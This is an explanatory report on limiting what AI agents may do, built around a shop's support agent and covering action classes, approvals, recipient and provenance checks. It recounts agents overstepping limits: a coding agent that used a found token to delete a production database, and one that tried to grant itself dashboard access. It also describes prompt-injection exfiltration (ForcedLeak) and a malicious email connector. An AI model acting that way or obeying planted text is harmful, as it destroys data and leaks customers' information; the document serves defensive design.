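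The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can publish a secret or delete a customer within seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want a permission to be forbidden by the ceiling or to require approval at every use if its misuse can't be undone.

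## Separating reads, reversible changes and destructive actions

Treating irreversible actions more strictly is not a new idea. An RBAC permission already pairs an operation with an object, so an administrator can let the *support* role read customer records but not delete them. When each of an agent's tools matches one such permission, the role check is enough. If Dana's agent has read_customer but not delete_customer, it can't delete customer records.

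Many agent tools, however, bundle operations together. A shell runs any command, a general API tool sends any request, and a database tool runs any SQL query. If the role check covers only the tool, it treats every query as the same operation. The shop can still solve this with conventional access controls, such as connecting the database tool through a read-only account.

A harder problem, as with the two emails in Dana's session, is that calls with the same permission can differ greatly in their effects:

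| Query | Permission needed | Effect in Dana's shop |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 77` | Read customers | Returns one name |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 9001` | Delete customers | Removes one test customer |
| `DELETE FROM customers` | Delete customers | Removes all 40,000 customers |

The last two queries need the same permission. Classical RBAC also can only allow or deny a call, and neither suits a deletion that is probably right but would be disastrous if wrong. Sorting calls by their consequences gives the enforcement point a basis for other responses, such as holding a call until someone has reviewed it.

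### Four classes of action

A simple classification covers all the tools in Dana's shop:

| Class | What the call does | Examples | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns information and changes nothing | search_tickets, read_customer | Allow within the task's limits |
| Reversible write | Changes something that the system can readily restore | close_ticket | Allow, and keep what is needed to undo it |
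| Destructive action | Deletes or overwrites something, or has another effect that nobody can readily undo | delete_customer | Preview it, hold it or ask a person |
| Outbound action | Moves data, money or a message to a party outside the agent's working environment | issue_refund, send_email | Check the recipient |

A call can belong to two classes, in which case both treatments apply. Sending an email, for example, is both outbound and irreversible. The class depends on the service behind the tool. Deleting a file is a reversible write if the service moves the file to a trash folder, and a destructive action if it doesn't.

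*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) applies a similar scheme to a commercial system that multi-branch businesses use to manage work orders. Of its 85 tools, 45 only read, 24 write within the caller's own area, and 16 "commit", meaning their effects are irreversible or reach beyond that area. Publishing content to every branch, for example, is a commit.

Somebody has to assign these classes. The tool's supplier knows best what the tool does, but the shop bears the loss if the supplier is wrong or dishonest.

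### Hints from the tool's supplier

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server attach four optional hints to each tool. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains what the agent's software should assume when a hint is missing and what it might do with each one:

| Hint | Question it answers | If missing, assume | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation |
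| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | If yes, warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | If yes, treat its output as untrusted |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

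Software can't safely base access decisions on a hint from an untrusted server, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete files when the agent calls it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked during its design how software could use a hint it can't trust. Part of the answer is that labeling a harmless tool destructive causes an unnecessary prompt, while labeling a destructive tool read-only may cause the user to lose data if the software skips the prompt. An organization can therefore accept hints that tighten controls and ignore those that loosen them until someone has examined the tool.

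Even an accurate hint applies to the whole tool rather than to each call. A general SQL tool must always be labelled destructive, so users would see a warning before every harmless query and would soon stop noticing it. The protocol's maintainers are considering whether software should evaluate some hints at run time. The MCP Blog (2026) also describes proposed hints for tools that send data out and for reversible tools, since a destructive tool may still offer an undo. The maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls, rather than hints, for guarantees.

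### Classes computed from a tool's effects

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs agents without relying on the supplier's description. Its developers at Amazon wrote it in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. Tools can reach files, networks and other programs only through a fixed list of effects, such as reading a file or sending a web request, and code that tries to go around the list doesn't compile.

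Each effect has a rating for how much L3M can undo. There are four ratings, from strongest to weakest:

1. Read-only: there is nothing to undo.
2. Reversible: L3M can restore the earlier state.
3. Agent-reversible: L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change.
4. Irreversible.

L3M rates each tool by its least reversible effect, so a tool that reads files and also runs shell commands counts as irreversible. A supplier may declare its tool less reversible than this rating, but L3M refuses to start if a tool is declared more reversible. L3M doesn't distinguish between SQL queries, so any tool that runs SQL on a remote database goes into the strictest tier, along with the shell.

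The reversible rating depends on a working undo. Before a tool changes a file, L3M saves the old contents so that a rewind can restore them. A rewind can't recall anything that has left the computer, such as a web request.

If tokens limit the reach of every effect a tool uses, L3M treats the tool as "tame" and lets it run without review, even if its effects are irreversible. The reasoning is that a person already approved that reach, for example by choosing which websites the agent may contact. This makes sense for a narrow token but would be dangerous with a broad one. If Dana's shop issued a token for the whole customer table, the rule would let the agent delete all 40,000 customer records without review.

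Eisenach and colleagues measured how much an agent loses without a shell on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of computing tasks, with three attempts at each. In L3M, Claude Opus 5 solved 27.0 per cent of them using only tame tools and 41.7 per cent when it also had a shell. The same model solved 59.5 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with all permission checks off. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the difference between Claude Code and L3M with a shell to L3M being new and untuned. The difference between the two L3M results is a better measure of what an agent loses when restricted to tame tools. That loss is considerable, as the agent solved about a third fewer tasks without the shell.

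### How arguments change the risk

L3M's ratings don't depend on how many records a call affects. Pan and Hou's system does take this into account. Each tool has a registered risk level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical), and the facts of each call raise or lower it:

risk = registered level + sum of the adjustments, kept between 0 and 3

A call that ends up at 2 or above needs a person's approval. Suppose that Dana's shop registers delete_customer as high and keeps no copy of deleted customers. Two requests would then score as follows:

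| Rule | Delete one test customer | Delete 400 real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered level | 2 | 2 |
| More than 10 records: +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Batch of more than 5 items: +1 | 0 | +1 |
| No way to undo: +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Exactly one record: −1 | −1 | 0 |
| User's own branch only: −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Result | 1, medium | 4, reduced to 3, critical |
| Decision | Runs at once | Waits for approval |

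(Two more rules add a level for touching another brand's data and for overwriting published content. Neither applies here.)

The rules give sensible answers in both cases, but partly by luck, because they don't distinguish a test customer from a real one. Deleting a single real customer would also score 1 and run immediately, and an agent that deleted 400 real customers one at a time would get the same score for each call. To prevent this, the shop could mark delete_customer as always needing approval, which Pan and Hou's tool descriptions allow, and exempt records labelled as tests.

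Over four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed something and raised the risk level unnecessarily in 23 of them. Pan and Hou present this as a false alarm rate below 2 per cent. They also report that 18.3 per cent of such calls were escalated on average, which would be about 228, so roughly one escalation in ten was a false alarm. Their figures don't cover dangerous calls that the rules failed to escalate, which are the more serious error.

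### Permission modes for a whole session

An operator can also set a general level of caution for a session. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a system for running agents with four permission modes:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| read-only | Read and search, but change nothing |
| plan | Inspect things safely and make plans, but not write files or memory |
| workspace-write | Edit project files; Agentao asks about broad shell or network actions and denies destructive commands |
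| full-access | Use ordinary tools freely, with fixed checks on high-risk actions |

For each call, Agentao goes through its checks in this order:

1. Deny calls that fail the fixed safety checks.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool without a read-only label.
3. Apply the deny rules for this run.
4. Apply the operator's own rules. The first match decides.
5. Apply the rules of the current mode. Again, the first match decides.
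6. If nothing matched, ask a person if the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

Because the checks run in order, an operator's rule that allows all file tools takes effect at step 4, before plan mode's rules, so the agent could write files while it was supposed to be planning. Read-only mode avoids this because its check comes second. Step 6 is also more permissive than it needs to be. If no rule covers a tool and its description doesn't require confirmation, the call goes ahead, whereas Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate would block it. A final rule that denies everything else would prevent this.

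Jin and colleagues' main example closely resembles Dana's work. An agent reads a support ticket, looks up the customer and drafts a reply, all without side effects outside the shop. Agentao then lets the agent send the reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Separating drafting from sending is a good idea, but the model supplies the confidence score as an argument. Text from an outsider that gets the model to send a message could also get it to report a confidence of 0.95. Jin and colleagues have not measured how well Agentao works.

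Modes also help only if people use them. According to Model Context Protocol, about 17 per cent of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

### Answers between yes and no

Once it knows the class of a call and its context, the enforcement point has six possible responses:

| Response | What happens | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call runs at once | Reads within the task's limits |
| Preview | The service reports what would change, without changing it | Bulk edits |
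| Delay | The call waits for a set time, during which someone can cancel it | Messages and payments |
| Stage for undo | The call takes effect, but the service keeps the old data for a while | Deletions |
| Ask a person | The call waits for a decision | Rare actions with serious consequences |
| Refuse | The call never runs | Anything outside the role or task |

A preview would show Dana that a request to "remove old accounts" covers 400 customers when she expected four. Pan and Hou require a preview for every commit. In their test of 50 tasks, an agent completed 88 per cent with their tools and 64 per cent with conventional ones, while the average time rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. Their tools also accept descriptions instead of exact identifiers and suggest next steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the previews.

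Staging a destructive action so that it can be undone helps even when nobody recognises the mistake beforehand. Replit (2025), a platform for building software with agents, keeps deleted databases for seven days. This protection is worthless if the agent can also permanently delete the saved copies. The copies still need to be deleted eventually, because customers who ask the shop to erase their accounts presumably want them gone too.

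When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to ask, so L3M by default refuses any call it would otherwise have asked a person about. In Dana's shop, a deletion that comes up at night could wait until morning.

### Deciding when to ask

If Dana had to confirm every refund and email, she would be asked twice about a ticket she could have handled herself in a few minutes. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small language model to choose between executing a call, asking the user and refusing. The model receives the task, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call, and any notes on the user's preferences.

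Chen and colleagues collected 9,203 proposed calls from simulated office work on real software and from existing test sets. Two language models labelled each call according to 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Four patterns lead to execution, such as a change to a record that an earlier search identified. Five lead to a question, such as a payment without an amount. The other five lead to refusal, such as a mass deletion meant to stop a service from working.

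Safety Sentry assigns a probability to each answer. If refusal has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise, it compares the other two:

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

The system executes the call if *q*, the probability of executing divided by the combined probability of executing and asking, reaches a threshold set by the operator. Otherwise, it asks the user. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. Then *q* = 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67, so the system executes the call if the threshold is 0.65 but asks the user if it is 0.68. The threshold with the fewest combined errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

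The results were good on the software it had trained on and weaker elsewhere:

| | Familiar software | Unfamiliar email service |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Correct decisions by Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.7% | 93.5% |

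Safety Sentry had an advantage in the comparison with Claude because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, while Claude had only a written instruction. Safety Sentry's smaller lead on the email service is probably closer to what a shop could expect. A check adds 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent needs for each step.

Safety Sentry still allowed, or passed to the user, about 7 per cent of the calls it should have refused. It also reads the results of earlier calls, so text planted in them might influence both it and the agent. Chen and colleagues intend it as one layer among several. After fixed rules have blocked the forbidden calls, the shop could use it to decide which permitted calls Dana sees.

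L3M reduces the number of questions put to a person by having a second model review each risky call. The agent can then go ahead with a call the reviewer considers safe, choose a safer tool, withdraw the call or defend it. A person decides only if the agent and reviewer still disagree. In Eisenach and colleagues' tests, a quarter of all tool calls were shell calls, and 2.4 per cent of shell calls ended in disagreement. A person would therefore get about six questions per 1,000 tool calls, compared with 251 if they had to approve every shell call. The reviews increased the number of model calls by about 85 per cent. The tests used ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether the reviewer would recognise false justifications from an agent under an attacker's influence.

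### What makes an approval sound

An approval protects the shop only if it applies to the exact call that runs. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test in which an agent was supposed to request access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala concludes that a user's approval should cover only a single request.

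Approval for a deletion in Dana's shop therefore has to name the agent, the action and the exact customers. Pan and Hou's system saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later runs the saved version, so the agent can't expand the deletion from one customer to 400 in the meantime. The approval should also expire and work only once, even if a failed connection makes the agent repeat the request.

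The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. An agent that controls Dana's browser could click a confirmation button, so for serious actions Vuppala wants proof that an agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. Dana also needs a preview from the service of what it will do, because the agent's summary might leave out the important part, whether by mistake or because of planted text.

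Saving the arguments doesn't stop the data from changing. If on Monday Dana approves deleting "customers inactive for two years", the group may include different people by Wednesday. The approval should therefore list the customers, and just before deleting them the service should check that they are all still inactive.

None of this helps if Dana approves requests without reading them. Chen and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to trust machines too much and ignore alarms, citing research from 1997 and 2012 on automation and medical software. The evidence on agents is thinner. The 93 per cent approval rate among one coding agent's users may reflect habit, or most of the requests may have deserved approval. A shop could test how carefully its staff read requests by occasionally inserting a harmless one that they should reject.

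### A production database deleted with a valid token

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The incident began in staging, the environment where developers try out changes. The agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's API asked for no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume, so they were lost too. The latest backup PocketOS could still recover was three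 months old, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway later restored the data.

The token was valid, but in a statement quoted by gu-log, Crane says PocketOS created it for routine work on internet domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the deletion. A confirmation prompt in the agent's software might not have, because the agent sent the request through a general shell command and the software would have had to recognise a deletion inside a web request.

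Staging for undo would have made the deletion recoverable even with the overly broad token. Railway already had this safeguard, but only for people using its website's dashboard. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that volumes deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while deletions through the API were immediate and final. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the grace period didn't apply to the API. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to all deletions. This changed the same API call from a destructive action to a reversible write, at least for two days, without any change to the agent or its permissions.

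### Why reads still need limits

The agent could delete PocketOS's database only because it had first read a file containing a token. Reading the file changed nothing, so a system that allowed all reads would have allowed this one. L3M is stricter. It lets agents freely read files in their own folders, but puts a tool that reads files elsewhere in the same tier as the shell.

Reads can't be undone either. The shop can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it can't take back an address that an outsider has seen. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. For the same reason, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers say the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do in the session. The emails may also contain planted instructions.

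Pan and Hou let agents use read tools freely but limit the results. A branch manager's agent that searches for tickets gets only those from the manager's own branch. Dana's shop could limit read_customer to customers with an open ticket. An hourly cap on records would also help. At 20 an hour, an agent would need 2,000 hours to read all 40,000.

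## Checking who receives an outbound action

After an agent reads a customer record, it still has to send the record somewhere before an outsider can see it. A recipient check tests whether the task permits the destination of an outbound action. The check on Dana's role can't test this because it ignores the call's arguments, which include the destination.

### Arguments that act as destinations

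A recipient check first has to find every destination in a call. An email goes to everyone in the "to", copy and blind-copy fields, and other tools have destinations that are easier to miss:

| Action | Destination | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | To, copy and blind-copy addresses | The other recipients can't see a blind copy |
| Make a payment | The payee's account | The agent may have changed stored payee details earlier |
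| Open a web page or submit a form | The web address | The address itself can contain data |
| Share a folder | Its members | Files that anyone adds later reach the same members |
| Create a calendar event | Its guests | Guests also get the notes and attachments |
| Set up mail forwarding | The forwarding address | Later messages leave without another tool call |
| Give someone access to an account | The new user, owner or login key | The data leaves later, when that person fetches it |

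*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) lists 21 sensitive arguments in the tools of seven test agents. They include recipients, bank account numbers, event participants and the new owner of a software repository, as well as arguments that aren't destinations, such as amounts and passwords.

Some tools send money without taking a recipient as input. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of shopping tasks in which the refund tool takes only an order number and sends the money to the bank account linked to the shopping account. Another tool can change the user's stored bank account number, so it needs a recipient check even though it sends nothing itself. Dana's shop could avoid the problem by always refunding the card the customer paid with, so the agent would have no payee to choose.

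Opening a web page sends the full address to the server, and a model can write customer data into that address. If a tool lets the model choose the address, the shop should treat opening the page as an outbound action too, even though it looks like a read.

### A fixed list of permitted recipients

The simplest check compares every destination with a list that an administrator wrote beforehand. Write *D*(*c*) for all the destinations of a call *c*, including copies, and *L* for the list:

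allow(*c*) ⇔ *D*(*c*) ⊆ *L*

The recipient check applies in addition to the role check and the other limits on the call. It blocks an email if even one blind-copied recipient is not on the list of allowed recipients. The check needs no language model, and nothing the agent reads can change the list.

How well the recipient check protects Dana's shop depends on what the administrator lists. A list of domains would have to include the large public mail providers, because many customers use them, and the outsider may well have an address with one too. A list of registered customers' full addresses is stricter, but the outsider could join it by opening an account. Both lists allow the email to the customer on ticket 418.

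A fixed list, like those in ScopeGate, is also the same for every task. In an example from Sequeira and Iqbal, users of an office agent sometimes ask it to email someone called Lily. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text instructs the agent to send Lily a message that the attacker wrote. The list allows both emails if the administrator includes her address and blocks both otherwise. Fixed lists therefore work best for destinations that rarely change and that the agent uses for one purpose, such as the shop's parcel service.

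Approving a domain can also approve outsiders who have accounts on it. Suppose the shop allows a file-sharing service so that staff can exchange photos of damaged goods. An outsider with an account on the same service could receive the customer file, unless the allowlist names individual accounts.

### A trusted domain that expired

List entries can become unsafe without anyone changing the list. In 2025, Noma Security found a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports its severity score as 9.4.

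An outsider could plant instructions in a sales enquiry. When an employee asked the agent to process it, the agent could collect customer data and send it out in a web request. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains for such requests, but SecurityWeek reports that one of them had expired. An attacker could have registered that domain and received the data there. The check would have passed because it compared domain names without verifying who owned them.

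According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and the new protection dates from 8 September. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began blocking its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted URLs.

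The remedy is therefore a stricter list, which needs upkeep. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warns administrators to add every outside domain their agents need or risk disruption. They should also remove domains that the agents no longer use. Removal is easier to forget, because an unnecessary entry doesn't cause complaints the way a missing one soon does. Software could at least check regularly whether any domain on the list has expired or changed hands.

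### Recipients taken from the task

A narrower check accepts only the recipients that the user's request calls for. Write *T* for that set:

allow(*c*) ⇔ *D*(*c*) ⊆ *T*

If the request doesn't call for an email, *T* contains no email addresses, so every email fails the check, even one to someone on the shop's general list. This solves the problem with Lily, since deleting a calendar event doesn't require a message to anyone.

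Summers and colleagues build such a check with a technique from databases. Their software treats each proposed tool call as a new row in a table and tests the row against policies before the tool runs. When a task begins, a language model copies facts from the user's request into a separate table, keeping the exact spelling of addresses and account numbers. In their notation, a policy for Dana's email could look like this:

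```
SINK        SendEmailInput
DIMENSION   TaskFacts
CONSTRAINT  SendEmailInput.recipient = TaskFacts.customer_email
ON FAIL     RETRY('Email only the customer on ticket 418.')
```

SINK names the calls the policy covers, DIMENSION names the table of facts to compare them with, and CONSTRAINT is the test. If a call fails the test, the tool doesn't run, and the agent gets the message in the last line.

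A language model also writes the policies, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Summers and colleagues instruct it to cover every tool that sends data or money to a particular person or account, even if the task doesn't need it. When the request authorises no recipient, the policy compares the recipient argument with a placeholder that matches no real address, so every call fails. In one task, a user asks the agent to buy a smart watch. The agent can put the watch in the basket and check out, but it can't transfer money to anyone.

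The policies check a message's recipient, not its contents. Summers and colleagues reject searching the message body for secrets because a legitimate email may contain the same text. They argue that private data can't reach an attacker if the message can go only to the recipient authorised by the task. This argument holds unless the authorised recipient shouldn't see the data.

The design has a gap because each policy tests only an email's main recipient field. The software can't test the copy and blind-copy fields because they contain lists, and a policy that included such a test would block every email. Planted text could therefore get the agent to keep the customer in the main field and blind-copy the outsider. Refund notices rarely need copies, so the shop could remove both fields from its send_email tool.

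Web addresses are another weak point. If the request names a website, the policy restricts the agent to it. Otherwise, Summers and colleagues apply no policy to web visits, because an agent looking things up online has to follow links that nobody could list beforehand. They leave unexpected addresses to a separate layer of checks. Without that layer, data could leave in a web request, as it could have with ForcedLeak. Dana's agent doesn't need to browse, so the shop can leave out web tools.

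### What the agent learns from a refusal

Blocking a call protects the shop, but Dana still wants her refund notice. When a policy blocks a call, Summers and colleagues' software tells the agent which test failed and which tables contain acceptable values, and the agent tries again.

They compared this specific message with two simpler responses to a violation, using Qwen3 235B on tasks that contained text planted to divert the agent. All three stopped almost every attack because the policies were the same. Ending the task at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 per cent, and a general notice that the agent had violated a security policy lowered it by 10.5 per cent. With the specific message, task success was 6.5 per cent higher than with no defence.

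Explaining the rule to an agent carries little risk, even if the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The agent learns only that the recipient must match the address in the task facts, and it can't change those facts.

The message can't help the agent complete a task if the policy is wrong. In another set of tests, the model Kimi K2.5 completed nearly every task without a defence and fewer with one, because some generated policies forbade safe actions. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that other policies may be too loose or missing. Refunds follow a fixed pattern, so Dana's shop could write one policy by hand and fill in the ticket number each time.

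### From a name to an address

Dana's request contains no email address. She asked the agent to email "the customer", so some component has to turn those words into an address before the check can compare anything. If the agent does this by reading the messages on the ticket, the outsider may supply the answer. Ordinary software can do it more safely:

1. Take the ticket number from Dana's request.
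2. Find the customer number in the ticket's own record, ignoring the text of the messages.
3. Look up the email address in that customer's record.
4. If there is exactly one address, save it as the permitted recipient. Otherwise, ask Dana.
5. When the agent proposes an email, compare all its recipients with the saved address.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit customers' addresses during the task, or planted text could change the address before step 3.

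To resolve a request like "send this to Anna", Sequeira and Iqbal trust the contacts list but not the inbox, because anyone can send an email and sign it "Anna". The contacts list is trustworthy only if outsiders can't add themselves to it. Some mail programs save new correspondents automatically, which could let an attacker become a contact by starting a conversation. If the list contains two people named Anna, the software should ask the user instead of letting the model guess.

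A single address can also stand for several recipients. Suppose the shop has a group address for its suppliers, and one member is the private account of somebody who left a supplier last year. A check on the group's address alone would approve that person too. The mail system should therefore expand the group and any groups inside it, then check each member. It should do this when it sends the message, because the membership may have changed since somebody approved the email. Shared folders need similar checks, because saving a file in one makes it available to every member, although the call names only the folder.

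A server at an approved web address may also redirect the request to a different address, and most software follows such redirects automatically. A gateway can turn off automatic redirects and check each new address as if the agent had proposed it. Short links need the same check because they hide the final address. No check at the shop can stop a recipient from forwarding a message, and the shop has no way to find out if the customer's mailbox forwards everything to another person.

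### Checking where an address came from

The task check works if software can determine the recipient before the agent reads anything risky. Some requests don't allow that, for example when the agent has to find out who is responsible for a delivery before it can write to that person. A provenance check lets the agent discover addresses as it works, provided that a trusted source supports them. Write *S*(*r*) for the sources in which recipient *r* appears:

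allow(*c*) ⇔ for every *r* ∈ *D*(*c*), *S*(*r*) includes a trusted source

In AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply this rule to what they call bound parameters, the arguments that a policy's author marks as sensitive. The author also labels sources as trusted or untrusted, down to single fields in a tool's output. The user's request counts as trusted, and free text that tools return counts as untrusted. AgentCap then records which values each source supplies during the task.

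AgentCap's sample banking policy binds the recipient of a transfer. If an attacker plants an instruction in a transaction record to pay the attacker's account, that account appears only in untrusted text, so AgentCap blocks the payment. If the user's request contains the same account number, the payment can go ahead, even though the number also appears in untrusted text.

For Dana's shop, the policy could label the email address in a customer's record as trusted and the messages on a ticket as untrusted. The address of the customer on ticket 418 would then pass the check, and the outsider's would fail.

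However, policy authors need to choose the labels carefully. A helpdesk system may list everyone who replies to a ticket as a participant, including the outsider. Because the shop's own software fills in that list, a policy author could easily label it trusted, and the outsider's address would then pass the check.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao met this kind of problem in their tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some successful attacks used an argument that the policy hadn't bound, and others used a value from a field that it hadn't labelled. A third group changed only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The sample banking policy also leaves the amount unbound, so an attacker could still use planted text to try to inflate a payment to the right person.

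The provenance rule alone is looser in one respect than taking recipients from the task. If the outsider is a registered customer, planted text could get the agent to open the outsider's customer record. The outsider's address would then appear in a trusted source, and the email would pass the check. The shop should take recipients from the task where it can determine them and use the provenance rule for the rest.

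An agent may read an address in an email on Monday, save it in its notes and use it on Tuesday. AgentCap doesn't yet track where a value came from across sessions, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list this as future work. Until it does, the shop could treat every address from the agent's notes as untrusted.

### Learning which sources are normal

Agent-Sentry uses an agent's earlier runs, both legitimate ones and successful attacks, to learn which sources normally supply each argument. Somebody still has to sort the tools that read data into trusted and untrusted ones. During a run, the agent reports where it got each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry then decides in up to three stages:

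1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and the share that appears word for word in the user's request. The call runs if the probability is below 0.33, and Agent-Sentry blocks it at 0.66 or above.
2. For calls in between, Agent-Sentry looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. The call runs if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources this time. The list leaves out web addresses and message texts because they change too often.
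3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It sees the user's request, the proposed call, a few earlier calls, the reported sources and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

In the calendar example, Lily's address comes from a tool's output instead of the user's request, so the first two stages leave the email undecided even though her address is on the list. The judge finds nothing in the request about emailing anyone and blocks the email. It would probably also block the email to Dana's outsider, since that address comes from a ticket and doesn't appear in her request.

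On Sequeira and Iqbal's own test set, the classifier settled 96.1 per cent of decisions and 3.1 per cent went to the judge, which takes about 1.2 seconds per call. A shop would probably see more undecided calls if its agent often needed values from outside text. With the shopping test agent, the judge decided 15 per cent.

The agent reports its own sources, which is a weakness of the design because an attacker may already be influencing it. Agent-Sentry therefore searches the untrusted text for each value and treats any source it can't identify as hostile. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these tests make the design less dependent on accurate reporting by the agent, but don't remove the dependence. AgentCap avoids it by recording the values itself.

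The classifier also needs many examples. In one test, Agent-Sentry allowed only four of 11 legitimate runs by a shopping agent, and Sequeira and Iqbal attribute this to having too few such runs to learn from. They offer a version with hand-written detectors that needs fewer examples. Its first stage allows a call if none of its rules applies, whereas Summers and colleagues block an email or payment when the task authorises no recipient. A small shop with few records of past attacks would be safer with the stricter default.

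### When the right account appears only on a bill

Suppose someone in the shop's accounts department asks an agent to pay the first bill from a new lamp supplier. The correct account number appears on the bill and nowhere else. An attacker's account number would arrive in the same way, so a rule that rejects every value found only in untrusted text also rejects the legitimate payment. The four designs treat the bill differently:

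| Design | Genuine bill | Genuine bill with a planted line that gives another account | Convincing fake bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Blocked until someone adds the account | Blocked | Blocked |
| Environment Steering | Allowed if a model finds no planted instruction | Blocked if the model notices the line | Probably allowed |
| AgentCap | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Agent-Sentry | Allowed if the judge accepts it | Blocked if the judge notices the line | May be allowed |

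(The table assumes that Agent-Sentry's first two stages leave the payment undecided, as Sequeira and Iqbal expect with a new account number.)

Environment Steering uses a different type of policy when the task requires the agent to look up the recipient in a document. The account number must appear in the document the agent read, and a language model must find no planted instructions to the agent in that document. The first condition stops the agent from inventing an account number or taking one from an unrelated email. But any account number in the document satisfies it, including one in a planted line, so the policy relies on the language model to detect the attack. Summers and colleagues apply the same type of policy to some invitations, such as when a user asks the agent to add people who have requested a meeting by email.

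Agent-Sentry's judge checks which part of the document supplied the account number. It accepts a number from the ordinary payment details but treats one from a command such as "use this account instead" as a sign of an attack. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that this won't reliably catch a fake bill that looks like a real one. Environment Steering would probably have the same problem, because a fake bill needn't contain any instructions to the agent.

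AgentCap blocks all three payments unless the employee types the account number into the request. The shop could label account numbers on bills as trusted, but then the fake bill would pass as well.

Sequeira and Iqbal expect real users to supply at least one sensitive detail themselves, for example by giving the account number and letting the agent find the amount. They criticise existing tests for using requests such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", in which every detail comes from the file. Their expectation seems optimistic, because copying a long account number is the sort of chore people want an agent to take over.

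The usual precaution against fake bills still works when an agent handles payments. Before the first payment to a new account, somebody calls the supplier on a number that didn't come from the bill. The agent can prepare the payment, and a person confirms the account and adds it to the fixed list. Later bills from the same supplier need another call only if the account changes.

### When the connector adds a recipient

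Checking the agent's proposed call doesn't help if the tool then does something else. This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. Postmark, an email delivery company, says an impostor published the package under its name and built trust over 15 versions. The next version secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server.

The security company Koi attributes the change to a single added line of code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the version with that line to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads of the package before its removal. Far fewer companies may have lost emails, since some downloads could have been of earlier versions or by people who never used the package. The emails at risk included invoices and password reset links.

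If Dana's shop had used this package, her agent could have proposed a correct email to the customer on ticket 418. The email would have passed checks against a fixed list and the task's recipients, as well as a provenance check, but the attacker would still have received a copy. The attacker didn't need to plant any text, and a better model wouldn't have prevented this.

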